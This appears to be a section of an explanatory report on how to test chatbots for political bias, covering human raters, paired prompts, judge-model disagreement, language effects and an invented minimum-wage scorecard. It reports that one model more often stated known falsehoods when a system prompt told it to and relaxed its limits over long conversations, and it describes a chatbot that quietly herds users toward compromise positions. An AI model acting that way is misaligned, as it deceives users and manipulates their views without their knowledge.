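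When asked about the death penalty, a model made by Alibaba called for abolition because execution allows no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. This was one of the answers that people rated as left-leaning. A strength of using human raters is that they can notice what is missing without a list of axes. Republicans and Democrats both perceived a lean to the left, so the result doesn't depend on one party's complaints.

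But people can see a true statement as slanted. Hall suggests that users might see even a plain factual tone as biased, and the team plans to test questions where the facts are clear. Raters would also probably accept a chatbot that always recommended the midpoint, since it would seem to lean neither way. Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat often, and Hall says AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace them. A developer could keep the cost down by using models for routine tests and asking a smaller group of people from each side to check the answers the models disagree on.

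### What a good score can hide

A chatbot can become more even-handed while becoming less accurate. Mythos 5.1 improved on paired prompts, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions in system prompts to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions without web search, it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, because it declined to answer less often.

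A chatbot can also be biased by answering less accurately about some parties than others, which a test of tone won't detect. In a test on German party positions, Peters and colleagues traced the gaps between parties mainly to poor calibration and to answers that didn't stick to the supplied text, while biased wording contributed little. The largest gap appeared when they removed the relevant evidence, with Qwen's answers about Die Linke, a left-wing party, scoring 28 points below its answers about the other parties.

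A chatbot's score may depend heavily on the wording and language of the prompts. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, topic and language, they measured where the neutral passages fell between the supporting and opposing ones. About 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts making the same kind of request, such as whether they asked for a news article. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a model's position. Of the remaining, systematic variation, 62% involved the language and only 12% involved the model.

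The models' answers didn't lean the same way on every topic in any language, so a developer can't correct the slant with a fixed adjustment. All the models received the same translated phrases, and some of the slant may come from the translations. Even so, political slant is another reason to test a chatbot in every language it supports.

**American political categories may not fit other countries.** The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a press release on a 2026 study led by Stephanie Brandl, describes a test based on questionnaires that match Danish voters with candidates. When chatbots answered the questions themselves, their answers placed them at the centre or to the left of it. The researchers then invented voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance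 far too often, and some never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

The three favoured parties come from the far left, the centre and the free-market right. An average on a left–right scale could therefore look balanced even if several large parties received no recommendations. A test with only two sides cannot record this. In a country with many parties, the assessor should create voter profiles that clearly match each party and count how often the chatbot recommends the matching party.

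Anthropic's published test also covers only one answer to one short prompt. A chatbot may answer differently after a user has argued with it for ten turns. In its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set as a conversation went on. Testers of political chatbots should check for similar changes by repeating the paired prompts after a long, one-sided discussion.

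### Developers who grade their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each defined bias, wrote a test for it, supplied the grader and published the results. They also have reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic presented its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and federal agencies can now ask vendors for paired-prompt results.

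Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude in Anthropic's 2025 test, so the results don't look like simple favouritism. Anthropic also released the prompts and grading instructions, and tried other graders. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But the models may agree only because they miss the same things. The harder problem is that Anthropic trains Claude towards much the same idea of fairness that its test measures. Someone who thinks a fair chatbot should state its opinions openly would reject both the training and the test.

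A model used as a judge may also favour its own answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, four models judged the same answers. Of the six leading models compared, GPT-5.5 ranked first on average consistency when it was the judge, but fourth with each of the other three judges. Its winning margin was only 0.2 points, and Claude ranked last when it was the judge, so models don't always favour themselves. The result is still a good reason not to rely on one company's model to judge a close comparison.

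The strictness of the judge matters at least as much. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same pairs, the share that passed as even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The judges agreed that the weakest topics were gender, immigration and climate change. A pattern found by several judges is therefore more reliable than any single percentage, and scores from different judges are not comparable.

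Outside testing would help most. Anthropic says it is working with three organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University and the Foundation for American Innovation, on a wider review that covers political conversations. An outside assessor should keep some questions secret until after the test, because a developer can train on any questions it has seen.

### A scorecard for one chatbot

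Suppose an assessor is deciding whether a chatbot is ready to answer Americans' questions about the minimum wage, and sets a pass mark in advance for each of six measures. The numbers in this scorecard are invented.

| Measure | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Check 400 claims from its answers, half of them helpful to each side | At least 95% correct for each side | 97% and 96%: pass |
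| Calibration | Compare confidence with accuracy, separately for each side's claims | Within 5 points | 3 and 2 points too confident: pass |
| Even-handedness | 300 paired prompts and three companies' graders, with useless answers counted as failures | At least 95% from every grader | 95% to 98%: pass |
| Approval by side | Ask supporters of a large increase, opponents of any minimum, and people who want unions to set pay | At least 0.65 from each group, with gaps of 0.05 or less | 0.70, 0.69 and 0.66: pass |
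| Steadiness across users | Ask the same question from accounts whose memories show different politics, and rate the slant from −3 to +3 | Averages differ by 0.10 or less | 0.06: pass |
| Spread of opinion | Have 3,000 people rate a value statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, half of them on another subject | Standard deviation falls by at most 1 point more than in the control group | 30 to 24, against 30 to 29 in the control group: **fail** |

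The approval scale comes from the PARETO study, and the check with different accounts follows the Princeton audit. The statement in the last row is "The law should not forbid a wage that two adults have freely agreed."

The average rating of that statement was 50 before and after, so the chatbot caused no overall shift to the left or right. But people at both ends moved towards the middle, as in the earlier example of five people whose opinions converged. On a factual statement about pay, people moved towards the evidence, so they had learned something. Learning facts can't explain why they also became more moderate about whether adults should be free to agree on a wage.

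The assessor reads the transcripts and finds that most answers end with a sentence such as "A moderate increase may offer the best of both worlds." The accuracy check skipped that sentence because it is too vague to check. Paired prompts did not reveal it because both sides' answers contained it. Few people disliked it enough to lower their approval, and comparing answers between users would not have revealed it because every user got the same sentence.

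The first change is a new instruction in the system prompt not to recommend a compromise that the chatbot can't defend. In a new trial the standard deviation falls from 30 to 27, which is better but still fails. The assessor then asks committed supporters of each view to compare the chatbot's cases with their own. The case for having no minimum wage is weak because the chatbot writes that "some economists question how high the minimum should be", which is a different and milder position.

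Instructions alone may not stop a chatbot from favouring the centre, especially if its training rewarded mild answers. The developer could check whether the reward peaks at the political midpoint or whether raters gave extra credit to compromises. The developer could instead reward the chatbot for making each side's case as strongly as a real advocate would. The aim of sounding neither conservative nor liberal should then apply to the whole answer rather than to each case within it.

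After retraining, the standard deviation falls from 30 to 29, the same as in the control group. Approval drops to 0.67 among supporters of a large increase and 0.66 among opponents of any minimum, because each group now reads a stronger version of a view it dislikes. Both scores are still above the pass mark. If the spread had continued to shrink, the arguments themselves might have been changing people's minds, and the developer would have had less reason to intervene.

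The assessor also has to repeat the other tests, since stronger arguments may contain more false claims. Every new version of the model has to be retested too. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports two consistency scores, which average 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. A business that tested its chatbot on GPT-5 and upgraded to GPT-5.2 without retesting would have been relying on an outdated result.
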